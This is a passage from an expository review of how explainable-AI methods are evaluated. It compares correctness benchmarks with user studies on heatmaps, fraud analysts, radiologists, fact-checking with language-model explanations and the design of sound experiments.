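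Baer and colleagues designed an experiment to test only the second link. They generated curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random, and added a peak or a valley 30 points long at a random position in each. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B. The random movements produced peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap over the curve marked the position of the added peak or valley.

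A fully correct heatmap highlighted the 30 points that determined the class. In the other conditions, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, for example, it covered 21 of those points and 9 irrelevant points beside them. The researchers added the same kind of noise to every heatmap to make it resemble the output of a real attribution method, so the groups' heatmaps differed only in the position of the highlighted region.

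Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where to look, not whether a peak or a valley indicated class A, so participants had to learn that themselves. They practised on 20 curves and received the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more curves, with heatmaps but no feedback, and afterwards described the pattern they thought the AI used. The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness.

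| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy (guessing = 0.5) | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, and significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated drop was 0.066, or a little over one extra mistake in 20, but the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 0.148 to a slight improvement. Baer and colleagues had decided in advance that a drop of less than 0.10 would be too small to matter, and they could neither confirm a drop nor rule out one larger than 0.10.

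Between 70% and 55%, they found no significant drop and could rule out one as large as 0.10. They interpret the overall pattern as a threshold, somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler explanation is that people with 70% correct heatmaps were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. From 100% to 70%, the averages decline in two steps of similar size, as they would if understanding fell steadily until people were guessing.

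Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others scored close to chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. If everyone had guessed, the share of correct predictions would have had a standard deviation of about 0.11, close to the 0.125 in the 55% group. Less correct heatmaps therefore reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

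### What the experiment means for benchmarks

The experiment by Baer and colleagues is the best evidence so far that correctness benchmarks measure something that matters to people. Participants were assigned to groups at random and only the position of the highlighting changed, so the highlighting errors must have caused the loss of understanding. The experiment measured correctness as the overlap between the highlighted region and the region that determines the answer, which is similar to the scores in many benchmarks with synthetic data. A developer who uses such a benchmark to reject a method that often highlights the wrong region is probably protecting users from explanations they would learn nothing from.

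The experiment gives much less support for using benchmarks to choose between good methods. If the true difference between the 85% and 100% correctness groups is 0.066, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the same test, and this one had 51. Published differences between methods can be far smaller than 15 points. In the flight-delay benchmark by Islam and colleagues, SHAP and LIME differed by less than 0.01 in their average agreement with the baseline. No user study has shown that a gap that small affects people's understanding.

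It is also unclear where real methods would fall on this scale. Zhou and colleagues found that SHAP placed 69% of its credit in the altered part of their bird photographs. That figure is not comparable to the 70% condition, because random highlighting would have scored about 40% on the photographs and only about 15% on the curves.

Even with perfect heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people named the right pattern. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked what the AI used, not the curve underneath. They may have had trouble with the format of the explanation rather than its accuracy. This resembles the "where, not what" problem with the foxes, because a perfect heatmap showed people where to look but left them to work out what mattered there.

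Participants were poor judges of whether they had succeeded. In the group shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the group shown 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed, although that group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Participants' ratings correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy in the fully correct group, and almost not at all in most comparisons in the other groups.

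The experiment's tight control limits what its results can show. The simulated AI used one simple rule and never made a mistake, so a correct explanation was always right about both the AI and the task. A correct explanation of the wolf classifier is right about the AI but not the task, because it highlights snow, which has nothing to do with what makes an animal a wolf. Real attribution methods may also make other kinds of errors, such as dividing the credit wrongly between two features that both matter. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study measures the effect of making explanations less correct, but not their usefulness compared with no explanation. It also can't show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help them.

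### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Benchmarks for other kinds of explanation rely on similar assumptions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, like the sentence about a $4,000 debt in the loan example. They generated 85 of these for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is, and whether a patient has heart disease. They asked 167 people to rate the explanations on qualities such as plausibility, ease of understanding and overall satisfaction, then averaged the roughly 24 sets of ratings for each explanation into one quality score.

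They compared this score with seven standard metrics. For example, sparsity counts how many features the explanation changes, and proximity measures the total size of the changes. Another metric uses feature attribution directly. It takes the five most important features according to SHAP and calculates how much of their importance belongs to features that the explanation changes. Across all 85 explanations, six of the metrics, including the SHAP-based one, had correlations with the quality score below 0.1 in absolute value. The seventh, the trust score, had a correlation of 0.31. It measures how much closer the altered case is to training examples of its new class than to examples of any other class.

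The correlations between the metrics and people's ratings also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated negatively with several of the ratings, and Liedeker and colleagues infer that people preferred fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease none was significant. The inferred preferences may be wrong, because 1 was the most favourable answer on the rating scale and 4 the least, and the researchers do not mention reversing it. If they did not, a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes. Either way, the correlations differed between datasets, so no single metric would be a reliable substitute for the ratings.

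Liedeker and colleagues tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics, using several kinds of statistical model. On average, each kind of model predicted the ratings of new explanations less accurately than guessing the average rating would have.

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. It therefore shows that these metrics are not close substitutes for people's ratings, but can't rule out a modest correlation. It also measured opinions rather than understanding. In the experiment with curves, many people whose predictions were close to guesses still said they understood the AI, so even a metric that matched people's ratings perfectly might not identify the explanations that teach them most.

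### Is forward simulation a good measure of understanding?

Forward simulation is a more demanding test than a rating, but people can pass it without understanding the model. In the study by Baer and colleagues, 23 people in the fully correct group predicted at least 16 answers correctly, but only 12 of them named the right pattern. Nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of these 11 may have understood the pattern but been unable to put it into words, which is difficult with abstract curves. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes under the highlighting with certain answers, without working out the rule.

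The details of the test also affect what it measures, so a method could do well on one version and badly on another. Colin and colleagues let participants see the session's training examples during the test but showed no maps for the new images, so participants had to work out a rule from the examples and apply it to images without highlighting. Baer and colleagues left the heatmaps on the screen, so their participants only needed to learn how to read them.

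Some researchers define an explanation's correctness, or faithfulness, in terms of prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how faithful a language model's explanations of its own behaviour are by how much better an observer predicts that behaviour with them than without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that simulatability, the extent to which explanations let someone predict a model, can be seen as a special case of faithfulness. If correctness is defined this way, a more correct explanation helps the observer by definition, but it may not help a person who has less time, patience or background knowledge than the observer in the test.

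Prior knowledge and leaked answers can distort the results even when the observer is not human. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave the forward simulation task to language models. The language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets when they saw only a description of the task and the category names, with no explanations and no examples of the predictions they had to match. The original model had got half of the test cases wrong, so always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, the language models must have repeated at least 40% of the original model's mistakes, probably because they found the same cases confusing. Adding explanations usually changed their answers very little.

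Poché and colleagues then replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 1", so that the language models could no longer rely on prior knowledge of the categories. The explanation that now scored highest gave only the category each label stood for, with no information about how the original model made its decisions.

Human participants can take the same shortcuts, so Colin and colleagues included many of the model's mistakes and showed no maps for the test images. Even then, forward simulation measures only whether people can predict a model's outputs, not whether they can make better decisions than the model. Someone who could predict every output of the wolf classifier would still need to recognise a husky on snow to know when to overrule it.

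## Do feature attributions improve decisions in real tasks?

A loan officer who can see the model's recommendation has to judge whether it is right, but does not need to predict it. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, doubt that skill at predicting a model's output, called forward simulation, is either necessary or sufficient for better decisions. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's success at forward simulation did not predict how much the explanations helped them with a real task.

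For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, a is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice that the person overrules. Ideally, an explanation would raise both a and r. But it may just make all the advice more persuasive, which raises a and lowers r.

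Suppose an explanation raises the share of correct AI advice a person accepts from 90% to 95%, but lowers the share of wrong advice they reject from 40% to 20%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the person's accuracy stays at 80%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises from 85% to 87.5%, and if it is right 60% of the time, accuracy falls from 70% to 65%. In every case, the person now accepts 80% of the AI's mistakes instead of 60%. Researchers call accepting wrong advice overreliance, and it can increase even when average accuracy stays the same or rises.

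An experiment also needs a group that gets the advice without the explanation. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or from the advice.

### Fraud analysts

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe two projects that tested popular explanation methods, one on fraud detection and one on matching papers with reviewers. They conclude that existing methods are not useful for decision-making.

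The fraud project built on an experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). An online retailer's model scored each purchase for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approved low-risk purchases, blocked high-risk ones, and sent the rest to human analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed a sample of past purchases from this middle band, half of which were fraudulent. They first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and finally also the six features that contributed most to the score according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter computes Saabas values, the older attributions for decision trees.

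Amarasinghe and colleagues ran a more realistic version with the same three analysts, who reviewed purchases they had not seen before. The fraud rate was 15%, as in the retailer's middle band, and analysts could refer a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. Two new conditions used placebo explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed obviously irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

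They also measured performance in money. Using transaction records and the analysts' advice, they estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the retailer $300, and that blocking an honest one costs $80 in present and future sales. The table shows the loss as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. The times include ten extra minutes for each referral.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 50% fraud | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Revenue lost, 15% fraud | Seconds per purchase, 15% fraud |
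|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

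In the realistic version, analysts were faster and more accurate with the score than with the data alone, although the score did not significantly reduce the money lost. Adding explanations to the score had no measurable benefit, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down significantly. Placebos did about as well as the real explanations, even though analysts rated the information as much poorer when they saw placebos. Analysts were also more confident with real explanations. With LIME, they said they were sure of 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

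Accuracy is a poor measure for this task. Because 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every one would be 85% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy in any condition in the table. The LIME condition had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, though neither differed significantly from the score-only condition.

The score lowered accuracy in the first experiment, but the more realistic design reversed that finding. The finding about explanations changed less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They say the first experiment showed a statistically significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that no explanation was significantly better than the score alone. The fraud rate, the options and the number of purchases all changed between the experiments, so it is unclear which change affected the results.

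Both experiments had only three participants, who went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations. Their 500 purchases per condition may also have been too few to detect a modest benefit or harm.

The explanations may have failed because they highlighted data the analysts already had on the screen. In interviews, the analysts asked for information that an attribution doesn't contain, such as whether the highlighted features matched their team's past decisions and how accurate similar explanations had been.

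### Matching papers with reviewers

Scientific conferences use models to suggest reviewers for each submitted paper, and a senior academic makes the final choice. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a simplified version of this task with 271 crowdworkers. For each question, participants had three minutes to choose which of three news articles a short summary described. A model scored each article's similarity to the summary.

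In the 12 hard questions, the articles covered the same topic and differed only in small details. The model's top-scoring article was the right one only a third of the time, no better than guessing. A control group saw the scores alone, and the other groups also saw highlighted text:

| Highlighted text | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Words that affected the model's score, according to SHAP | 35.2% |
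| Key sentences chosen by a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to those in the summary | 58.6% |

SHAP made people significantly worse at the task. In one example, the right article about a Chilean volcano could be identified by the detail that the rivers had risen, but SHAP did not visibly highlight it. A correct attribution would not help here if the model had not used that detail. The SHAP highlights also used many shades of two colours, and participants who saw them were the most likely to complain of too much highlighting.

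Kim and colleagues designed the best highlights for the task by comparing the summary directly with the articles, rather than by explaining the model. Participants who saw these highlights were also about 20% faster than the control group. A benchmark for correctness cannot measure this advantage. Kim and colleagues had chosen SHAP over other attribution methods using a computational test of how far each method's numbers departed from random ones.

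Most participants in every group said the highlights helped, including those whose accuracy had fallen. None of them was a conference organiser. Organisers know the field and might have ignored unhelpful highlights.

### Heatmaps that helped inspectors and radiologists

Explanations have improved decisions in two experiments with experts, so Chen and Talwalkar's conclusion is too broad. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) randomly gave participants either an AI's score or the same score with a heatmap. In a Siemens factory, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal images and on images with a defect or lesion.

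| Result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps raised both a and r in the formula for the factory workers without slowing them down. The heatmaps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, which is almost exactly what an inspector wants to know. Workers also had a picture of a faultless board, so they could check the marked spot for a missing component. In the fraud experiments, an analyst who learned that the shipping address had raised the score still had to work out whether the address was suspicious.

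The radiologists did not find more lesions with heatmaps, but they raised fewer false alarms. They also overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. Their performance still improved because the AI was usually right. The AI's reported rates imply that it was wrong on 5 of the 50 X-rays, so p was 0.9. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 71% without heatmaps and 79% with them. If the AI had been wrong more often, accepting its advice more readily would have helped the radiologists less and could have done harm.

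The factory AI was also wrong on only five images, so the results for wrong advice depend on very few cases in both experiments. Neither experiment had a placebo heatmap, so they show that real heatmaps can help experts, but not how much of the benefit depends on the heatmaps being correct. Defects and lesions were also more common in the experiments than in the participants' normal work.

### Arguments or evidence from language models

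A language model can generate a fluent explanation for its answer, which may be more persuasive than a list of features. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. One group saw only the claims, another saw Wikipedia passages, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote from the same passages.

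| What people saw | All claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Participants had almost the same overall accuracy with the explanations as with the passages, and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanations were much less accurate than people who had no help. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly, so participants would have done better by always accepting its verdict.

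Of two other groups, one saw arguments for both sides and the other saw the passages and the explanation together. Both designs reduced overreliance, but neither significantly improved accuracy over the passages alone. No group saw GPT-3.5's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict itself may have caused much of the overreliance.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) included that missing comparison. All 208 participants saw a language model's verdict on eight claims and how certain it was, and could click to read the two documents it had used. One group also saw explanations of the verdict, and another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

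The explanations did not significantly change how often people used right or wrong verdicts. People used 39% of the wrong verdicts when they saw an explanation of the verdict, 32% when they saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and 36% when they saw neither. They said they relied on the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than on any other source.

Explanations did lead people to read less. Without one, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. This could be a problem if an explanation misrepresents its sources, although some participants said comparing the explanation with the sources helped them spot the AI's errors.

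Because every group could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself improved decisions. The documents were also unusually prominent. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people opened links to sources only 22–28% of the time. In a pilot that asked whether each claim was true, participants read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit.

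### Who benefits, and on which tasks?

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that explanations add little on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference.

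In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) likewise found that people did better with AI systems that explained their outputs, but that the explanations were not the main reason. In a later analysis with 4,589 participants, Haag (2026) found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, and no significant difference between types of explanation.

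These averages combine very different explanations and tasks, so they don't rule out large benefits in particular cases, such as the Siemens factory. Vaccaro and colleagues found that results varied greatly between experiments. People working with the AI usually did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same experimental design for different tasks. When identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

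Expertise alone does not predict who will benefit from an explanation. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with non-experts, heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the workers' 7.7. The fraud analysts were experts, but explanations didn't measurably improve their decisions. A better predictor may be whether people can quickly check what the explanation points to. Anyone can compare part of a circuit board with a picture of a faultless one. It is similarly easy to read a sentence that matches the summary, which may be why Kim and colleagues' own highlights worked. This pattern is tentative because the experiments also differed in data type, AI accuracy and display design.

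### Finding a fault nobody suspects

Developers also use attributions to decide whether a model is sound. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, tested a version of this with 796 crowdworkers. Participants saw feature importances for two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. Both models would be used on listings in New York, but participants did not know that one had been trained on listings in Los Angeles and was therefore worse.

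One group saw SHAP values, two groups saw the weights of simple linear models, and a placebo group saw random numbers. People chose the better model 61.6% of the time with SHAP and 54.8% of the time with the placebo. The difference was smaller with 19 numerical features (52.6% vs. 49.5%) than with eight more features, most of them categorical (69.5% vs. 60.2%). People who saw the weights of ridge regression, one of the linear models, did better than the placebo group on the smaller set of features (55.1%) but much worse on the larger one (46.7%).

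A control is necessary because the placebo group's 60.2% on the larger set would look like evidence that explanations work if it were compared only with guessing. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. The experiment had no group without explanations. All the participants were novices, so the results are little evidence of how professional developers would do.

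Attributions are most useful for debugging if they reveal a fault the developer had not thought of. A developer who already suspects that a cancer detector relies on a hospital's time stamp can remove the stamp and see whether the prediction changes. *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2022) examines the harder case, in which the developer does not suspect the fault. Chen and Talwalkar cite it as one of several negative findings that agree with their own.

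The wolf and husky experiments are more encouraging, but reliance on snow is easy to spot. A slight blur or a difference between two cameras would be harder to notice. Ribeiro and colleagues also showed their students only a faulty classifier, so the experiment could not measure how often people would see a fault in the attributions of a sound one. A developer needs to know that false alarm rate.

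## Are user studies a better measure than benchmarks?

User studies test explanations with people, which benchmarks don't. But several of the experiments on real decisions had too few participants, no placebo, or no group that worked without explanations, and these were among the more careful studies. Most XAI papers don't test explanations with people at all.

### How often do researchers involve people?

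The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and narrowed down the results as follows:

1. They found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract.
2. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract.
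3. They excluded 16 that presented no XAI method, such as literature reviews and philosophical arguments, which left 237.
4. Three people scored each remaining paper and found that 128 had tested their explanations with people.

The figure in the paper's title is based on 128 of the 18,254 papers that matched the first search, or 0.7%. Among the 237 papers whose wording suggested that people took part, the share was 54%.

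Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that the team had expected 30% or 40%. The 0.7% they found is almost certainly too low, because it counts about 18,000 papers that nobody read as having no human tests. The second search looked for "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "trial" or "interview", but it left out "study", so an abstract that mentioned "a user study with 40 doctors" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. In a separate review, *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

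Other reviews give higher figures because they cover different papers and count different things. The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found covers only leading machine learning conferences. In 2025, about 19% of the XAI papers at one computer vision conference and about 20% at one language conference claimed to include a user study.

*What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) examined 187 papers that apply AI to a practical problem, use SHAP or LIME, and call the resulting model explainable or interpretable. Of these, 152 (81%) did not evaluate the explanations. Computational tests counted as evaluation, so at most 19% of the papers included a user study. Some papers also introduced a new explanation method, which gave their writers a reason to test it. Of the 138 that introduced no new method, 86% had no evaluation.

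| Papers examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract | A test with people that the search found | 0.7% |
| 237 of those whose wording suggested human involvement | A test with people | 54% |
| 617 papers from three machine learning conferences | A claim to include a user study | 11% |
| 187 applications of SHAP or LIME | Any evaluation, with or without people | 19% |

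Practitioners seldom run user studies either. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked their 34 survey respondents how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Only four (11.8%) had run a user study, while 35.3% had used a quantitative metric and 44.1% had compared the explanations with expert knowledge. Comparing with expert knowledge measures plausibility, so a false explanation that agreed with the experts would pass. Another 23.5% had not checked, and most of these assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

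Even so, 76.5% of respondents said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, but few had tested this with users, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey.

### Problems with existing user studies

Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies they analysed did not compare explanations with a baseline or with placebo explanations. Researchers need a baseline to tell whether an explanation made any difference, and a placebo to tell whether its content mattered. Most of the studies were also hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and used participants and settings unlike those in real use.

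To repeat a user study, other researchers need to know who took part, what they did and how the experimenters scored them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reports that papers often leave out these details. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues classified as including human tests, 13 did not state their number of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and that many use crowd workers, who may not behave as real users would.

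Many samples are also small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 purely quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, only six of which acknowledged this as a limitation. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) examined 220 papers with user studies and found that 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size and 68.2% drew conclusions about people or users in general, not just the kind of people they had studied.

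Weak designs may also make explanations look more useful than they are. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines experiments that compared people who received AI advice with explanations to people who received the advice alone. Overall, explanations improved performance by an average of 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in experiments with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. Common problems included not fully reporting how people were assigned to groups, removing participants after assignment, and not planning the analysis in advance. The 0.28 is a rough figure because Haag rated only four studies as high risk.

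Sokol and Vogt observe that researchers treat user studies as the gold standard but often reuse questionable procedures, which produces confusing results that are hard to compare. Benchmark scores are much easier to reproduce and compare, but repeating a benchmark does not make it a measure of usefulness.

### Ratings can reward a false explanation

Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, how much they trust the AI, or which of two explanations they prefer. People can judge whether an explanation is clear and fits their expectations, but they usually can't tell whether it accurately describes the model. A false explanation will therefore get similar ratings to a true one if it looks as good, and may get higher ratings if the truth is surprising.

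Suppose researchers show one group maps that correctly highlight the snow behind each wolf, and another group false maps that highlight the animals' faces. People might well prefer the face maps, because looking at the face is a sensible way to recognise a wolf. The researchers then ask both groups how the classifier will label a husky standing on snow. The group shown the snow maps should correctly answer "wolf", while the other group will probably answer "husky". The false maps would then get higher ratings even though the true maps helped people predict the classifier's label more accurately.

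Trust has a further problem as a measure of success. An explanation that increases overreliance can also raise scores on a trust questionnaire.

In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues surveyed 97 papers with user studies. They found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects when researchers tested their understanding. Of these papers, 31 measured trust and about 20 measured how well people performed with an AI's help. Suh and colleagues found studies with even weaker measures, including some that only asked people whether they thought something was explainable and others that compared a new explanation with one that contained grammatical errors. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues warn that misleading evaluations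 may be slowing progress towards teams of people and AI that reliably outperform either alone.

However, false explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received "bogus" explanations of an AI's prediction, which were plausible but unfaithful. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who received no explanation, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

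Task performance is a stronger outcome than a rating because researchers can compare each answer with the right one. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend measuring performance rather than whether users find explanations plausible, satisfying or faithful. Average accuracy can hide overreliance, so researchers should also report results separately for right and wrong advice.

### What a sound study needs

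A sound study starts with a particular user and task. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, attributes the field's repeated disappointments partly to its failure to establish what explanations are supposed to do. For the lender's model, researchers might ask loan officers to decide whether to approve past loans with known repayment outcomes, and score each decision by the money it would have made or lost.

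The officers would all see the application and the model's recommendation. One group would see nothing else, another would also see the real explanation, and another would see a placebo. Researchers could then split the effect of the explanation into two parts:

(explanation − nothing) = (explanation − placebo) + (placebo − nothing)

An explanation's usefulness is the sum of two differences in participants' performance. The difference between having an explanation and having a placebo shows how much the information contributed. The difference between having a placebo and having nothing shows the effect of having something that looks like an explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that explanations may improve performance simply by making participants more engaged in the task.

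Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared three groups of online participants learning chess tactics. Participants practised on up to ten puzzles, and a computer recommended the right move whenever they made a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. A placebo group also read sentences such as "This move is the most advantageous," and the third group read useful explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then tried five new puzzles without help.

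The score for each puzzle was 1 divided by the square root of the number of moves times the number of seconds, so faster solutions with fewer mistakes scored higher. The average test score was 0.129 with useful explanations, 0.102 with placebos and 0.110 with no explanations. For a puzzle solved in two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 48 and 41 seconds. The formula above gives:

0.019 = 0.027 + (−0.008)

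Only the difference of 0.027 between the useful explanations and the placebos was statistically significant. If Shymanski and colleagues had compared the explanations only with placebos, they could have concluded that the explanations helped, but the gain over no explanation was smaller and could have been chance. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, although they had expected any explanation, even a placebo, to make people more satisfied than no explanation. A satisfaction survey alone would therefore have missed the difference in performance. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment is evidence about how to test explanations rather than about any XAI method.

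The placebo should closely resemble a real explanation, or participants may notice that it is uninformative and ignore it. One option is to show a real explanation of a different case. This has the right length and style and contains no information about the current case, but it might still teach participants something about the model in general.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used a placebo to test plain-English explanations that a language model had written for SHAP values. The explanations did not improve readers' accuracy on any of five tasks related to forecasts of a household's electricity use, but increased their confidence. The placebo comparison indicated that adding text increased confidence whatever the text contained. The readers were also language models, so people might respond differently.

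Researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, main outcome, sample size and exclusion rules before collecting data. In the chess experiment, the researchers excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants did not finish them, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. These rules seem reasonable, and they removed about the same share of attempts from each group, but they removed so much data that readers need to know nobody chose the limits after seeing the results.

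The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference that would matter. For a comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations, and the result is the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. A medium difference of 0.5 requires 64 people per group. The average gain of 0.09 that Haag found would require almost 2,000 per group.

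A difference that small may not be worth detecting. Peters and Carman warn that very large samples can make trivial effects statistically significant, so researchers should decide in advance how large an improvement would justify using the explanation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a study designed for about 53 people in each of six conditions, assuming a medium effect. The researchers recruited 320 people online for $6.10 each, or about $1,950 in total. Studies with laypeople can therefore be fairly cheap, but recruiting hundreds of radiologists or fraud analysts is much harder. If researchers expect to find only a few experts, the healthcare review recommends studying them in depth through qualitative methods such as interviews, rather than running a tiny experiment.

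### Correctness benchmarks as a first filter

Even a well-designed user study can't replace a correctness benchmark, because it would probably miss faults such as the one Lee and colleagues found in the Captum software.

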